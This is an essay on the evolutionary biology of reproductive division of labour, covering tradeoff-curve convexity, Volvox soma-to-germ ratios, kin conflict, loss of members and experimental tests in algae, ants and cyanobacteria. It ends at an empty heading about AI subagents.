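Specialists beat generalists when q is above about 0.85 with linear returns, or above about 0.93 with α = 0.9. A rough tendency to alternate is therefore not enough, at least for pure specialists, and the required accuracy rises as the curve becomes more concave.

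Signals that coordinate roles seem most likely to evolve after there are roles to coordinate, yet on a linear or concave curve specialists have an advantage only if coordination already exists. Cooper and colleagues infer that local sharing may have started fewer divisions of labour than Yanni's results suggest. Accelerating returns, by contrast, can favour specialists even when their roles are random. In the ring, for instance, randomly placed specialists beat half-and-half generalists when α is above about 1.29.

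Cells could overcome this obstacle without evolving a dedicated signal. They might instead respond to their number of neighbours or to the local concentration of a nutrient. The reviewers added that alternating patterns are common in physics and biology and can emerge from simple rules. Cooper and colleagues agree that an existing cue could be enough, but want evidence for it in each case. They see no need for similar evidence about accelerating returns, which follow from the physics and chemistry of the tasks.

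These explanations are hard to separate in cyanobacteria. Staps and Tarnita cite the bacteria's regularly spaced heterocysts as an example of the arrangement that Yanni's model predicts. The match is loose, because soma and germ alternate one for one in the model's filament, whereas heterocysts are much rarer in *Anabaena*. Signals between the cells also determine which become heterocysts, so coordination had to evolve before the division of labour or along with it. Cooper and colleagues think the division of labour more likely originated from accelerating returns, because photosynthesis and nitrogen fixation interfere with each other.

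Measuring the tradeoff curve alone would not settle such cases, because specialists can win on a concave curve too. Cooper and colleagues propose growing mixtures of helper and reproductive microbes and genetically altering how much each type cooperates. To test for accelerating returns, researchers would vary one type's cooperation at a time over at least three levels and check whether group fitness rises at an increasing rate. To test for a difference of position, they would check whether the effect on the group differs when helpers cooperate more and when reproducers do. To test for reciprocal specialization, they would vary both types' cooperation in every combination and look for an interaction between them, with at least one combination that beats a uniform group.

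## Chance, loss and conflict, and how many members become sterile

The basic model assumes that every group has the right mix of soma and germ, that all its members survive long enough to contribute, and that no member gains by staying fertile when it should be sterile. When one of these assumptions fails, generalists can do better even on a convex curve. The model also predicts equal numbers of soma and germ, but *Volvox carteri* has more than a hundred soma cells for every germ cell.

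### Taking roles at random

Suppose that each member of a well-mixed group becomes soma or germ with probability one half, independently of the others. If a fraction x of the members become germ, the averages per member are B = x and V = 1 − x, so

W = x(1 − x) = 1/4 − (x − 1/2)².

The group loses the square of its distance from an even split. A ten-member group with six germ cells loses only 0.01, while one with nine loses 0.16. The average squared distance is 1/(4N), so expected group fitness is

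(1/4)(1 − 1/N).

Pairs have an average fitness of 1/8, half that of a coordinated pair, because half of them consist of two soma cells or two germ cells and have a fitness of zero.

Identical generalists don't face this risk. On the mildly convex curve with α = 1.2, their fitness is 0.189. Random specialists average 0.188 in groups of four and 0.2 in groups of five, so they have higher fitness only in groups of five or more. The closer the curve is to a straight line, the larger the group must be for random specialists to outperform generalists.

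| α | W, all generalists | Smallest group in which random specialists win |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.247 | 73 |
| 1.05 | 0.233 | 15 |
| 1.2 | 0.189 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 0.125 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.0625 | 2 |

Michod remarked that specialization is harder in his simulation's groups of two because some of them contain only one type of cell. Random grouping also lowers the average fitness of his groups of six, from 0.255 to about 0.214 if half of all cells are soma and half are germ.

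Coordinating roles in a group of N members raises fitness by a factor of N/(N − 1), which doubles it for a pair but adds only 1 per cent in a group of a hundred. In the simulations of clonal groups in *Relatedness and the evolution of mechanisms to divide labor in microorganisms*, selection likewise favoured coordinated roles more strongly when groups were small, and also when cooperation was more essential.

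Small groups can also do worse when partners differ in ability. Field (2025), in *Role specialization and reproductive division of labour at the origin of eusociality*, lists mismatched partners and lack of coordination among the constraints on the first social bees and wasps. Suppose one member of a pair can do only half as much of either task as the other. If both specialize, the pair's total is 1 for one task and 0.5 for the other, so W = 0.5. If both split their effort equally and returns are linear, the pair's total is 0.75 for each task, so W = 0.56. Specialists have the higher W only when α is above about 1.09.

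### Losing a member

A group that starts with the right mix can lose it when members die. If one of two specialists dies before contributing, group fitness falls to zero. If one of two generalists dies, V and B both halve, so group fitness falls to a quarter of its original value.

*Asymmetry, division of labour and the evolution of ageing in multicellular organisms* (Pen and Flatt, 2021) describes a possible obstacle to division of labour that Rueffler and colleagues identified. Their analysis suggests that if a group often loses parts or suffers damage to them, selection for robustness, meaning a reliable ability to perform both tasks, may work against specialization.

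We can work out how much loss it takes. Let each member survive to contribute with probability q, independently of the others. In a group that starts with half soma and half germ, expected fitness is q²/4. For half-and-half generalists it is

4^(−α) × [q² + q(1 − q)/N].

The second term in the brackets is the advantage of robustness. A generalist's death lowers V and B together, and so does its survival raise them together, which gives a higher average product than when the two vary independently. Specialists still win if

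4^(α−1) > 1 + (1 − q)/(qN).

With α = 1.2, generalists win in pairs when each member's risk of death is above 39 per cent. In groups of ten, they win only when it is above 76 per cent. Larger groups protect specialists in this way only if deaths are independent. If a single event can kill all its soma, a large group is as vulnerable as a pair.

Pen and Flatt studied loss and replacement in a simulated population of 100,000 organisms with two cells each. Each cell split its resources among foraging, repairing damage and reproducing. The cells pooled the food they found, and their genes determined how they shared it. Damage built up over time and made a cell more likely to die. In one version, an organism died if either of its cells died. In the other, the surviving cell divided to replace the lost one.

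A sterile cell evolved in both versions when dividing cells split their damage evenly. Without replacement, the sterile cell put more into foraging and repair than its reproductive partner did. With replacement, it put everything into foraging and nothing into repair. It died more often, but its partner could replace it.

The results changed when the division of damage could also evolve. Without replacement, one cell still took over reproduction. With replacement, both cells reproduced at similar rates, though one kept all its damage when it divided and the other passed on a little over half. Replacing lost cells can therefore lead to an extreme form of soma or to no sterile cell at all, depending on how cells inherit damage. Pen and Flatt present these runs as proofs of principle and do not fully analyze the model.

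Neither version tests the robustness argument directly. If any death kills the whole organism, a surviving generalist can't carry on alone. If the survivor can always rebuild the organism, it doesn't need to have been a generalist. Robustness helps generalists only when a group can continue after a death but can't restore the missing role in time.

The sterile cell in Pen and Flatt's simulation evolved without accelerating returns, since they chose functions with diminishing returns. They attribute the specialization to the cells' ability to share food unequally. Two cells with different amounts of food are likely to have different best uses for it. When the simulation forced the cells to share equally, specialization no longer evolved.

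### Relatives and cheats

Sterile soma can evolve only if it helps others that carry the same genes. The basic model guarantees this by assuming clonal groups, in which the best outcome for the group is also best for every member's genes.

A group of five soma and five germ cells has V = 5, B = 5 and W = 25. If a mutation turns one soma cell into a germ cell, V falls to 4, B rises to 6 and W falls to 24. The group loses 4 per cent of its fitness, but the mutant cell now produces a sixth of the offspring instead of none. If new groups formed by mixing unrelated cells, the mutation could spread.

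A mutation that keeps cells from becoming soma cannot spread far if every new group grows from one cell. A daughter of the mutant cell grows into a group made entirely of mutants. Without soma, the group's viability, V, is zero and the group dies. Michod considers this single-cell stage probably the most basic way multicellular groups limit conflict.

Groups of relatives that are not clones fall in between. Under Hamilton's rule, an act that lowers the actor's fitness can spread if the fitness others gain, multiplied by their relatedness to the actor, is greater than the fitness the actor loses. Relatedness is 1 between clones and one half between full siblings in most animals.

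Suppose a group has ten generalists, each splitting its effort equally between viability and fecundity, and each member's offspring equal its own fecundity times the group's total viability. With α = 2, a member that becomes soma gives up 0.63 units of offspring and adds 1.69 to the others' total, so relatedness must be above 0.37 for soma to evolve. With α = 1.2, it gives up 1.89 and adds 2.21, which raises the threshold to 0.86. By this rough calculation, siblings could evolve soma on the strongly convex curve but not on the mildly convex one.

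The germ role has no such requirement. With α = 2, a generalist that becomes pure germ in the same group raises its own offspring from 0.63 to 2.25 and reduces the others' by 10 per cent. Michod calls both kinds of specialist altruists, but within a group that shares viability, only the soma cell gives up offspring.

Cooper and West (2018), in *Division of labour and the evolution of extreme specialization*, modelled groups whose members can help each other but may not share all their genes. They found that large efficiency benefits and low conflict within the group usually favour division of labour. According to *The evolution of division of labour*, a University of Oxford news item about the study, division of labour can evolve because it benefits the individuals that specialize, and close kinship makes it more likely. It may evolve even when conflict is strong if members need cooperation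 to survive or reproduce.

In the simulations of microorganisms mentioned above, lower relatedness also made division of labour less likely, reduced the proportion of helpers and generally shifted groups from coordinated roles toward random ones. Conflict can therefore worsen the problem of chance by weakening selection for the coordination that would solve it.

The need for cooperation can explain why unrelated members help, but it doesn't easily explain why they would become sterile, because a member that helps its group survive benefits directly only if it might still reproduce. *Fitness drivers of division of labor in vertebrates* draws a similar distinction between eusocial insects and vertebrates. Most eusocial insects, whose colonies have permanently sterile workers, live among close relatives, and the workers benefit only through those relatives. Vertebrate groups usually have lower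 relatedness, and their helpers can still breed. Division of labour evolves more easily in such groups when cooperation is crucial for survival and its benefits are spread evenly.

### Complete, partial and reversible sterility

Cooper and West found that selection favours extreme specialization, as it does in the basic model with a convex curve. Under extreme specialization, some individuals depend entirely on help from others. These dependent individuals correspond to pure germ, but their dependence alone does not imply that their helpers are fully sterile.

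A member can also be sterile for only part of its life. In *Volvox aureus*, unlike *V. carteri*, the reproductive cells develop late, sometimes from cells that were already somatic. Termite species differ in a similar way. *Division of labour as key driver of social evolution* describes wood-dwelling species in which all members work as larvae and can later reproduce, either at home or in a new colony. In species that forage outside the nest, helpers and reproductives develop along separate paths, and some helpers never reproduce.

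Reversible sterility protects a group against loss. Suppose the survivor of a specialist pair can go back to doing both tasks. While both members live, the pair has the specialists' fitness of 1/4. After one death, the survivor has the same fitness as a surviving generalist. On a convex curve, such a pair has a higher expected fitness than a pair of generalists, whatever the risk of death. The advantage depends on the survivor switching quickly enough and on both members keeping the equipment for both tasks, which may make them less efficient than permanent specialists.

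### Why *Volvox* has so much soma

*V. carteri* has about 2,000 soma cells and 16 germ cells, or 125 soma cells for each germ cell. *Molecular and cellular dynamics of early embryonic cell divisions in Volvox carteri* describes how these numbers arise. Five equal divisions produce 32 cells. Sixteen of them then divide unequally, each producing a large future germ cell and a small future soma cell. The large cells divide this way twice more and stop, while the small cells go through about three further rounds. If all the small cells divide in every round, the embryo ends with 1,920 soma cells and 16 germ cells. One more round would double the number of soma cells without changing the number of germ cells.

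The number of soma cells varies. *Morphology, taxonomy and mating-type loci in natural populations of Volvox carteri* reports 1,400 to 3,000 soma cells and up to 16 germ cells in *V. carteri* strains from Taiwan. *V. africanus* from Thailand has about 1,500 to 6,000 soma cells and 2 to 8 germ cells (*Morphology, mating system and taxonomy of Volvox africanus*), and a *Volvox* described in *A New Morphological Type of Volvox from Japanese Large Lakes* has 2,000 to 10,000 soma cells and 4 to 8 germ cells. By contrast, the *Astrephomene* colonies described earlier are only about 6 per cent soma.

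One way to account for unequal numbers is to give survival and reproduction different weights. Tverskoi, Makarenkov and Aleskerov (2018), in *Modeling functional specialization of a cell colony*, replace W = VB with

W = V^a B^c,

where a and c are positive. If a share s of the cells are pure soma and the rest are pure germ, then V = s and B = 1 − s. W is largest when a/s = c/(1 − s), which gives

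s = a/(a + c).

If viability and fecundity have equal weight, half of the cells should be soma, as in the basic model. If viability has twice the weight of fecundity, two thirds should be. Tverskoi and colleagues cite volvocine algae as support, because colonies generally have more soma in still water, where swimming matters more, than in mixed water.

Such weights could explain moderate differences, but *V. carteri* would need a/c = 125. A 1 per cent fall in viability would then reduce fitness as much as a 72 per cent fall in fecundity. The weights should also have some biological meaning. Tverskoi and colleagues discuss a version in which a is the generation time and c is 1. This makes sense if V is survival per day, because survival over a generation of T days is then V^T. Solari, in *The Evolutionary Ecology of Multicellularity*, gives a 48-hour generation for *V. carteri* in the laboratory,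 so T = 2 and the sterile share would be only two thirds.

The size of the germ cells seems a more promising explanation. In the Taiwanese strains, soma cells are up to 10 micrometres wide and germ cells up to 92, so a full-grown germ cell has nearly 780 times the volume of a soma cell. In a colony with 2,000 soma cells, sixteen germ cells of that size would make up about 86 per cent of the total cell volume.

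Larger germ cells do not by themselves change the best proportion. If each one could make ten times as many offspring, W would be ten times higher at every proportion, and the best group would still be half germ. The best proportion does change if the colony has a fixed amount of material to divide between germ and soma. When a germ cell takes as much material as k soma cells, W = VB is highest if half the material goes to each kind, which means k soma cells per germ cell. In *V. carteri*, the total volumes of germ and soma are equal when the germ cells are about 50 micrometres wide. But germ cells pass through that width as they grow, so the match does not confirm the rule.

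### What a larger colony has to support

Solari, Kessler and Goldstein (2013), in *A general allometric and life-history model for cellular differentiation*, relate the share of soma in a colony to the number of cells it must make to produce the next generation. Each reproductive cell in an n-cell colony has to make n new cells, so a colony with a sterile share s must make n²(1 − s) cells in total. A 128-cell colony must make 16,384 cells if it has no soma, and 4,096 if three quarters of its cells are soma.

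Soma therefore helps in two ways, by reducing the number of daughters that the colony has to build and by supplying more of the swimming and nutrients that each one needs. In the model, growth and survival suffer only when this supply falls short of demand. If germ cells contribute nothing to supply and both quantities scale simply with cell number, the ratio of supply to demand is proportional to

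s/[n(1 − s)].

To keep this ratio constant, the number of soma cells per germ cell must rise in proportion to colony size. Solari likewise concludes that larger colonies need more soma per reproductive cell to overcome the limits on swimming and nutrients.

The swimming data give a rough estimate of how many soma cells a colony needs. If each soma cell can carry 28 small cells besides itself, as estimated earlier, a fully grown germ cell in a colony of n cells needs n/28 soma cells to keep it afloat. For *V. carteri*, that is 72 soma cells. But force per cell falls with colony size as n^(−0.21), which raises the requirement to about 410. The actual number, 125, lies between the two estimates, and the higher one fits the observation that *V. carteri* sinks once its daughters have formed.

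Including the loss of force also makes the required number of soma cells per germ cell rise roughly as n^1.21. Across the 18 species that Zhang and colleagues compared, the share of germ cells fell as n^(−1.2), which means the number of soma cells per germ cell rose almost as the model predicts. The agreement is probably partly luck, since some colonies don't stay afloat for their whole lives, but it suggests that carrying large daughters explains the ratio better than an extreme weight on survival does.

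Large size also makes so much soma possible. As in Zhang's later model, sterile cells reduce growth less in larger colonies. A 128-cell colony with the same share of soma as *V. carteri* would have only one germ cell and leave one offspring per generation, so its population could not grow even if every offspring survived. *V. carteri* has 16 germ cells, and by the same formula it could grow at about 36 per cent of the rate of a colony made entirely of germ cells.

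### Scarce resources and unlike cells

Tverskoi and colleagues also limit the resources available to the whole colony, and every unit of fecundity or viability uses some of this common supply. They find that a shortage can undo specialization when the tradeoff curve is convex and produce it when the curve is concave, the reverse of the usual rule.

Two cells on the convex curve v = (1 − b)² show how this happens. If each unit of output uses one unit of resource, a pure soma cell and a pure germ cell together use 2 units. Two generalists with b = 0.5 and v = 0.25 produce less, so they use 1.5 units. When the supply is only 1.5, they are the only possible pair on the curve, and W = 0.5.

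This result assumes that every cell works at full capacity. If cells can work below capacity, a soma cell with v = 0.75 and a germ cell with b = 0.75 also use 1.5 units, and their W of 0.56 is again higher than that of the generalists. The reversal on a concave curve depends on the same assumption. On v = 1 − b², two specialists use 2 units and have W = 1, while two generalists working at capacity would use more than 2. But if each generalist works below capacity and produces 0.5 of each component, the pair uses 2 units and also reaches W = 1.

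Tverskoi and colleagues consider cells that work below capacity. They show that when the resource supply alone limits fitness, every arrangement that produces the best totals of V and B is equally good. A shortage can therefore remove the advantage of one arrangement without giving the other an advantage. Real cells may have minimum resource needs that prevent them from working below capacity, in which case the original result is more relevant.

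If each cell has a straight tradeoff line but the lines differ in steepness, every cell in the best colony specializes completely, except perhaps one. The cells that lose the least viability per unit of fecundity gained become germ. Their number depends on both the weights a and c and the cells' abilities, so the split between germ and soma need not be even.

Becoming a specialist may itself be costly. Tverskoi and colleagues mention a 2010 model by Sergey Gavrilets that includes the cost of plasticity, the ability of cells with the same genes to develop in different ways. In the basic model, if this cost reduces the fitness of a specialized group by a fraction k, specialists win only when

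k < 1 − 4^(1−α).

The limit is 75 per cent when α = 2 and 24 per cent when α = 1.2. If the members of a ten-cell group also take their roles at random, the limit for α = 1.2 falls to 16 per cent.

*Evolution of irreversible somatic differentiation* shows that, in small organisms, a high penalty for turning soma into germ can favour permanent sterility if the penalty for turning germ into soma is low. High penalties in both directions make specialization less worthwhile.

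## What has been measured, and whether the curve itself evolves

To draw a tradeoff curve, researchers need the viability and fecundity of members at several levels of reproductive effort. Two points define only a straight line, so even the half-and-half test needs three. Living organisms are rarely found at that many levels, because selection keeps solitary cells close to their best balance of tasks, and a colony with complete germ and soma contains only the two ends of its curve.

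In 2004, Rueffler and colleagues knew of no study that had shown the curvature in detail "for any life-history trade-off in a specific organism". Two years later, Michod and colleagues quoted them and proposed measuring the initial cost of reproduction instead, which they considered more practical. This measurement only requires comparing a sterile cell with one that reproduces a little.

*Costs of reproduction in flowering plants*, a 2025 review, notes that researchers have rarely examined the shape of the tradeoff in plants. This is partly because plants use nutrients and biomass to reproduce, but the resulting loss is in fitness, and there is no reason to expect that loss to increase linearly with the resources used. The review suggests that long-lived plants may have concave tradeoffs and short-lived perennials convex ones, but these are expectations based on how the plants live.

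Two studies from 2026 also don't measure curvature. *Bottleneck size drives the evolution of cooperative traits* compares 13 wild isolates of the bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus*. Isolates that formed spores more efficiently tended to germinate less efficiently, with a correlation of −0.60. This shows the direction of a tradeoff but not its curvature. *Evolution of Senescence by Damage Accumulation That Accelerates With Age* fits a curve relating ageing to reproduction in several mammals, including humans and lions. However, it derives the curve's shape by assuming that each species is already at evolutionary equilibrium, so we can't use that shape to test whether selection leads to the best point on the curve.

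It is not known how easily a female social insect can move resources from one task to another. Field cites an estimate that a solitary digger wasp uses about half as many resources to produce an egg as to feed the offspring. If all her resources were transferable, a female that only laid eggs could lay three times as many, and one that only collected food could collect 50 per cent more. One layer and two foragers would then raise as many offspring as three females working alone, so specialization would bring no gain, as with any linear tradeoff.

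Real specialists could do better than this because they gain experience and switch less often. But a solitary female usually has only one or two ripe eggs at a time, and daylight hours limit her foraging, so specialists could also do worse. Field says that nobody knows how flexible females were when division of labour first evolved.

### Algae that evolved with a predator

Bernardes, John and colleagues (2021), in *The evolution of convex trade-offs enables the transition towards multicellularity*, tested for convexity in *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii*. They split each of ten genetically uniform strains between two flasks and added the rotifer *Brachionus calyciflorus* to one flask of each pair. This tiny animal filters algae from the water and has more trouble eating cells that stick together. For six months, they replaced about half of each culture with fresh medium every seven to ten days.

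The estimate of about 500 generations assumes that the algae doubled every 0.4 days, as they do in ideal conditions. The true number may be much lower. The replacements required only about 18 to 26 doublings, plus an unknown number to make up for cells that died or that the rotifers ate.

Bernardes and colleagues then isolated 8 to 12 clones per flask and tested them at least 20 generations later, so that any differences were likely to be inherited. Cells grew in groups in 49 of the 97 clones from flasks with rotifers, but in only 15 of the 112 from flasks without them. Groups evolved in all ten strains with rotifers and in four without them.

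To measure survival, the researchers fed each algal clone to rotifers and recorded how fast the rotifers multiplied. Slow rotifer growth meant the algae were well defended. They measured reproduction by how much the algae grew over three days, judged by how much light the culture blocked. On average, clones that formed groups survived better than single-celled clones but grew more slowly.

To find the shape of the tradeoff, they fitted the equation

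y = ax^k,

where y is algal growth and x is rotifer growth. They took a negative exponent k as evidence that the curve was convex.

| Clones | Exponent k |
|---|---|
| All single-celled clones | −0.34 ± 0.10 |
| All group-forming clones | −0.56 ± 0.24 |
| Group-forming, from flasks with rotifers | −0.52 ± 0.28 |
| Single-celled, from flasks with rotifers | no significant relationship |
| Group-forming, from flasks without rotifers | too few clones to fit |
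| Single-celled, from flasks without rotifers | −0.47 ± 0.12 |

This test can't distinguish a convex curve from a concave one. The second derivative of the equation is ak(k − 1)x^(k−2), which is positive whenever k is negative and a and x are positive. Every falling curve of this kind is therefore convex, whatever the shape of the data. For example, on the concave curve v = √(1 − b²), viability is 0.98, 0.92, 0.80 and 0.60 at b = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. A straight-line fit to the logarithms of these four points gives an exponent of −0.32, almost the same as the published value for single-celled clones. A better test would compare a falling straight line with curves that can bend either way.

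The direction of the relationship is also unclear. Rotifers grow fast on poorly defended algae, so a tradeoff should make algal growth rise with x. A negative exponent makes it fall, which would mean that better-defended clones also grew faster. Bernardes and colleagues describe the result as a tradeoff, so they may have reversed the survival scale before fitting the curve, but their methods don't mention this. Alternatively, the rotifers may have affected the growth measurements, since the algae grew alongside a fixed rotifer population, according to the methods. A clone that rotifers ate heavily would then feed them well and also appear to grow slowly. It should be possible to check this against the published data.

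Bernardes and colleagues fitted curves only to evolved clones, not to the ancestral strains, although their title suggests that convexity evolved during the experiment. The exponent for groups that evolved with rotifers, −0.52, is very close to the −0.47 for single cells that evolved without them. By this test, even single-celled clones have a convex tradeoff, whereas Michod and colleagues predicted a concave one in single cells and increasing convexity in larger groups.

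### Recurrent mutations, but no evidence of sterile cells

The genetic results give stronger evidence that the groups adapted in similar ways. Bernardes and colleagues sequenced nine pairs of clones. Each pair had a group-forming clone from the flask with rotifers and a single-celled clone from the flask without them. They found 181 variants that the group-forming clones shared and the single-celled clones lacked, compared with 83 the other way round. Of the 181 variants, 59 were in coding regions and 24 probably altered a protein.

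Five of these protein-altering variants were in *DUF3707*, which belongs to a family of genes for proteins in the matrix around volvocine cells. Changes there could help hold daughter cells together. Other variants were in or near genes involved in taking up nutrients and responding to carbon dioxide stress, and Bernardes and colleagues suggest that these variants reduce the disadvantages of living in a group. The researchers did not test these effects directly. They also compared every clone with the same reference genome, so they can't tell whether a variant arose in the groups or in the single cells.

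Even an accurate curve from this experiment would not show whether sterile cells benefit a group. Each point represents the survival and growth of a whole clone, while the theory is about the combinations of survival and reproduction available to one cell in a group. Some clones grew only as groups and still multiplied, so at least some of the cells in those groups must have reproduced. Other clones produced both groups and single cells. Bernardes and colleagues could not tell whether these were stages of one life cycle, and they left open whether such a mixture would be advantageous.

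Groups have also evolved under a different predator. *De novo origins of multicellularity in response to predation* (Herron, Borin and colleagues, 2019) reports that two of five *C. reinhardtii* populations exposed to the single-celled predator *Paramecium* became multicellular within about 750 generations. So predation can favour groups, but neither experiment shows that it then favours division of labour within them.

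### Turning *Volvox* specialists into generalists

Researchers could use mutants of *Volvox carteri* to measure individual cells in the middle of the curve. Michod and colleagues describe mutations in one or a few genes that change how a known number of cells split their effort. In *regA* mutants, about 235 would-be somatic cells become unspecialized and eventually reproduce. In *lag* mutants, nine would-be germ cells swim before reproducing. Colonies with mutations in both *glsA* and *regA* have about 561 cells, all unspecialized, and resemble an oversized *Eudorina*.

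The average swimming force of a motile cell is about half the normal value in *regA* mutants and a quarter in the double mutants. Michod and colleagues take this as evidence of a real and measurable initial cost of reproduction. It shows that cells swim less well when they also reproduce, but the shape of the tradeoff curve depends on how much reproduction they gain for the lost swimming force.

If swimming force stands in for viability, a *regA* cell with half the normal force lies on a straight line when it has half a germ cell's fecundity, and below the line only if its fecundity is lower. A cell with a quarter of the normal force could be a half-and-half cell on the convex curve with α = 2, or a cell on a linear tradeoff with three quarters of a germ cell's fecundity. Researchers would need to count the offspring of the changed cells to tell these cases apart.

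Mutants may also be poor generalists. A *regA* mutant cell starts out as soma and later begins to reproduce, but its lineage has not been selected to combine swimming and reproduction well. A cell whose ancestors had always done both might swim better at the same fecundity. The mutants could therefore make the tradeoff look more convex than it was when soma first evolved.

### Selecting for colony size in *Pleodorina*

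In *Fitness trade-offs and developmental constraints in the evolution of soma*, Herron, Ghimire and colleagues (2014) tested a prediction of the theory instead of measuring the curve. If soma evolved to keep large colonies moving, selection on colony size should change the proportion of soma, and the effect should depend on how much swimming matters.

Researchers worked with *Pleodorina starrii*, in which some cells are sterile and the others can both swim and reproduce. After crossing strains to create genetic variation, they selected on colony size in still and mixed water for about 40 generations. They expected swimming to matter more in still water.

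In the largest size class, colonies from still water did have a higher proportion of soma than those from mixed water. Among colonies of 16 to 64 cells, the proportion also rose with size. But the 4-cell and 8-cell colonies had the highest proportions. The theory predicts the opposite, because small colonies carry small daughters and should need little soma.

Herron and colleagues suggest that an evolutionary constraint prevents the smallest colonies from reaching the best proportion of soma. This is plausible because colonies of the same strain varied up to 16-fold in cell number, so mutations that suit a 64-cell colony may also affect a 4-cell one. However, they inferred the constraint from the mismatch it is meant to explain, so it needs independent evidence. Herron called the results mixed in *Pleodorina study featured on NAI website*. The difference between still and mixed water supports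 a link between swimming and soma, but it doesn't establish the tradeoff's curvature, because a greater need to swim could raise the share of soma on curves of more than one shape.

### Groups that never divided their labour

Many colonial animals have never evolved specialists. Simpson (2012), in *The evolutionary history of division of labour*, found colonial and social groups with no division of labour despite up to 500 million years of evolution. He argued that existing explanations could not account for this because they all imply that differences in function arise easily.

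Simpson proposed that reproductive specialists must evolve before other members can specialize in tasks such as feeding or defence. He used evolutionary trees to compare when each kind of specialist appeared in animals ranging from bryozoans, which are small colonial animals, to buffalo and humans. Reproductive specialists always appeared before the other specialists or at the same time. Species without reproductive specialists also had fewer types of member.

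According to the convexity theory, the undivided colonies may lack specialists because their tradeoffs are concave. But conflict between members, poor coordination and frequent losses could also prevent specialization. Unless someone measures the curves, the absence of specialists is not evidence for any one of these causes.

*Eudorina elegans* can develop cells resembling soma after a cold shock, according to *Plasticity and the evolution of group-level regulation of cellular differentiation*, although biologists had considered all its cells alike. Some small volvocine species may therefore be less uniform than they seem, which weakens the inference that their curves must be concave because they lack specialists.

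Turner, Bell-Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Larger colony sizes favour greater division of labour between queens and workers*, traced how workers lost the ability to reproduce across 546 ant species. The earliest workers could probably reproduce fully but did not while a queen was present. Generally, workers' capacity for sexual reproduction declined first, then they could produce only males, and finally some became completely sterile. Ant workers therefore seem to have specialized in their behaviour before they lost the physical capacity to reproduce.

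A strongly convex curve measured in a living species could be partly a result of specialization rather than its original cause. Some ant queens are 300 times larger than their workers, and some workers have no ovaries. Members of such colonies would be very poor generalists, but the first social females were nearly alike and could both reproduce and work. Field describes a feedback in which larger groups favour more specialized workers, whose greater efficiency allows groups to grow larger still.

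### How a tradeoff can break

The basic model treats the tradeoff curve as fixed, but the curve depends on genes and environment and can change when they do. Bourrat and colleagues, who reject the idea that fitness moves from cells to groups, make this change central to their account of how new individuals evolve. In the first of three phases, cells form groups. In the second, selection moves their traits toward the best point for group life on the ancestral tradeoff. In the third, rarer mutations allow combinations of traits that the ancestor could not achieve, a step Bourrat and colleagues call tradeoff breaking.

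In the first model, a single trait determines how cells divide their investment between the survival and growth of the group. A mutation that increases one investment decreases the other, so a population can only move along the tradeoff curve. For example, on the curve with α = 2, a cell with b = 0.25 and v = 0.25 can raise its viability to 0.81 only by reducing its fecundity to 0.01. A mutation that raised v to 0.4 while leaving b at 0.25 would break the tradeoff, because no division of effort on the old curve gives both values.

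Their second model allows such mutations but makes them uncommon. It treats survival and growth as separate traits, and mutational effects on the two have a correlation of −0.9. The model assumes that these effects are normally distributed, so about 86 per cent of mutations improve one trait and worsen the other, while only 7 per cent improve both. If the two traits are equally variable, the variance along the tradeoff is 19 times the variance across it.

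The simulated population therefore first moves quickly along the old tradeoff, then slowly away from it. Bourrat and colleagues note that the fast phase may be short or missing. Cells might also break the tradeoff without new mutations if they can already develop in different ways.

Breaking a tradeoff doesn't necessarily favour specialists. If a mutation doubled both outputs of a half-and-half generalist on the curve with α = 2, a group of these generalists would do as well as a group that is half germ and half soma, and any further improvement would put the generalists ahead. Trypanosomes, for example, are parasites that avoid a conflict between swimming and dividing by doing both at once.

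Other changes could help only cells that are already specialized. Suppose each specialist becomes better at its task by a fraction g. A well-mixed group that is half germ and half soma then has a fitness of (1 + g)²/4, calculated from per-cell averages. This is higher than the fitness of generalists that split their effort equally if g is above about 0.15 on the concave curve with α = 0.8, or above about 0.41 on the more concave curve with α = 1/2. On a straight line, any improvement is enough. Such changes could preserve a division of labour that began for another reason, but they can't explain how it began if they are useful only once specialists exist.

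### A new curve or a new mixture of cells

As one example of tradeoff breaking, Bourrat and colleagues plot photosynthesis against nitrogen fixation in cyanobacteria, using data from earlier studies adjusted to a common scale. The single-celled *Cyanothece* and *Crocosphaera*, and *Plectonema*, a chain of similar cells, do well at one task or the other depending on the time of day. Chains of *Trichodesmium* do both at once, in different cells that look alike. *Anabaena*, with its specialized heterocysts, performs even better. Bourrat and colleagues conclude that *Trichodesmium* and *Anabaena* seem to have broken away from the tradeoff.

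But the measurements are for populations, so they don't show that the conflict inside a cell has changed. When the curve is convex, the averages for a group of specialists lie beyond it even though each cell is still on it. *Anabaena* could show the same pattern because its cells divide the work.

Bourrat and colleagues use "tradeoff breaking" broadly enough to include division of labour along an unchanged curve as well as changes to the curve itself. In one model they discuss, cells live in separate patches and disperse between them. Sterile cells help the others disperse, so the group can spread more widely without slowing its growth as much. They call the appearance of these sterile cells tradeoff breaking because they compare the group with what the ancestral cells could achieve.

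The period of measurement also matters. *Crocosphaera* alternates between the tasks, so its daily totals could be much closer to those of a chain that does both at once. Measurements over whole days would show how much of the difference comes from the time of sampling.

Their other main example comes from the *Pseudomonas fluorescens* experiments mentioned earlier. In most of the evolved lineages, cell number fell as persistence rose. Two lineages evolved a genetic switch that let the bacteria move quickly and predictably between two stages of their life cycle, and their persistence then improved without a fall in cell number. The switch is a plausible mechanism for breaking the tradeoff, but two unusual lineages are little evidence for a general pattern. Bourrat and colleagues call for better statistical methods for characterizing tradeoff breaking.

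To tell a new curve from a new mixture of cells, researchers would have to map the ancestor's curve using variants with many levels of reproductive effort, then measure each type of evolved cell separately in the same conditions. If each type still lies on the ancestral curve, only the cells' effort and the mixture of types have changed. A type beyond the curve would show that the curve has moved, but only if the ancestral variants had already reached their limits, because an ancestor poorly adapted to the laboratory could improve in both survival and reproduction without the curve moving.

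Bourrat and colleagues suggest reconstructing ancestral traits from evolutionary trees, assuming that they were close to the best values for solitary life, or measuring them directly in evolution experiments. The first two methods would usually identify only the ancestor's position on its curve. Direct measurement could supply the other points.

Mutations that turn specialists back into generalists offer another test of whether the curve has changed. If it has not, the reverted cells should do as well as ancestral cells that divide their effort in the same way. If they do worse, evolution has probably made the two tasks harder to combine.

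Bernardes and colleagues took their ten strains from a culture collection, so researchers may still be able to measure the ancestors' tradeoffs. They could also test the variants that supposedly reduce the costs of living in groups. If those variants have shifted the curve, groups with them should grow faster than equally well-defended groups without them. If the variants only move groups along the old curve, any faster growth should come with weaker defence.

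## What viability and fecundity could mean for AI subagents

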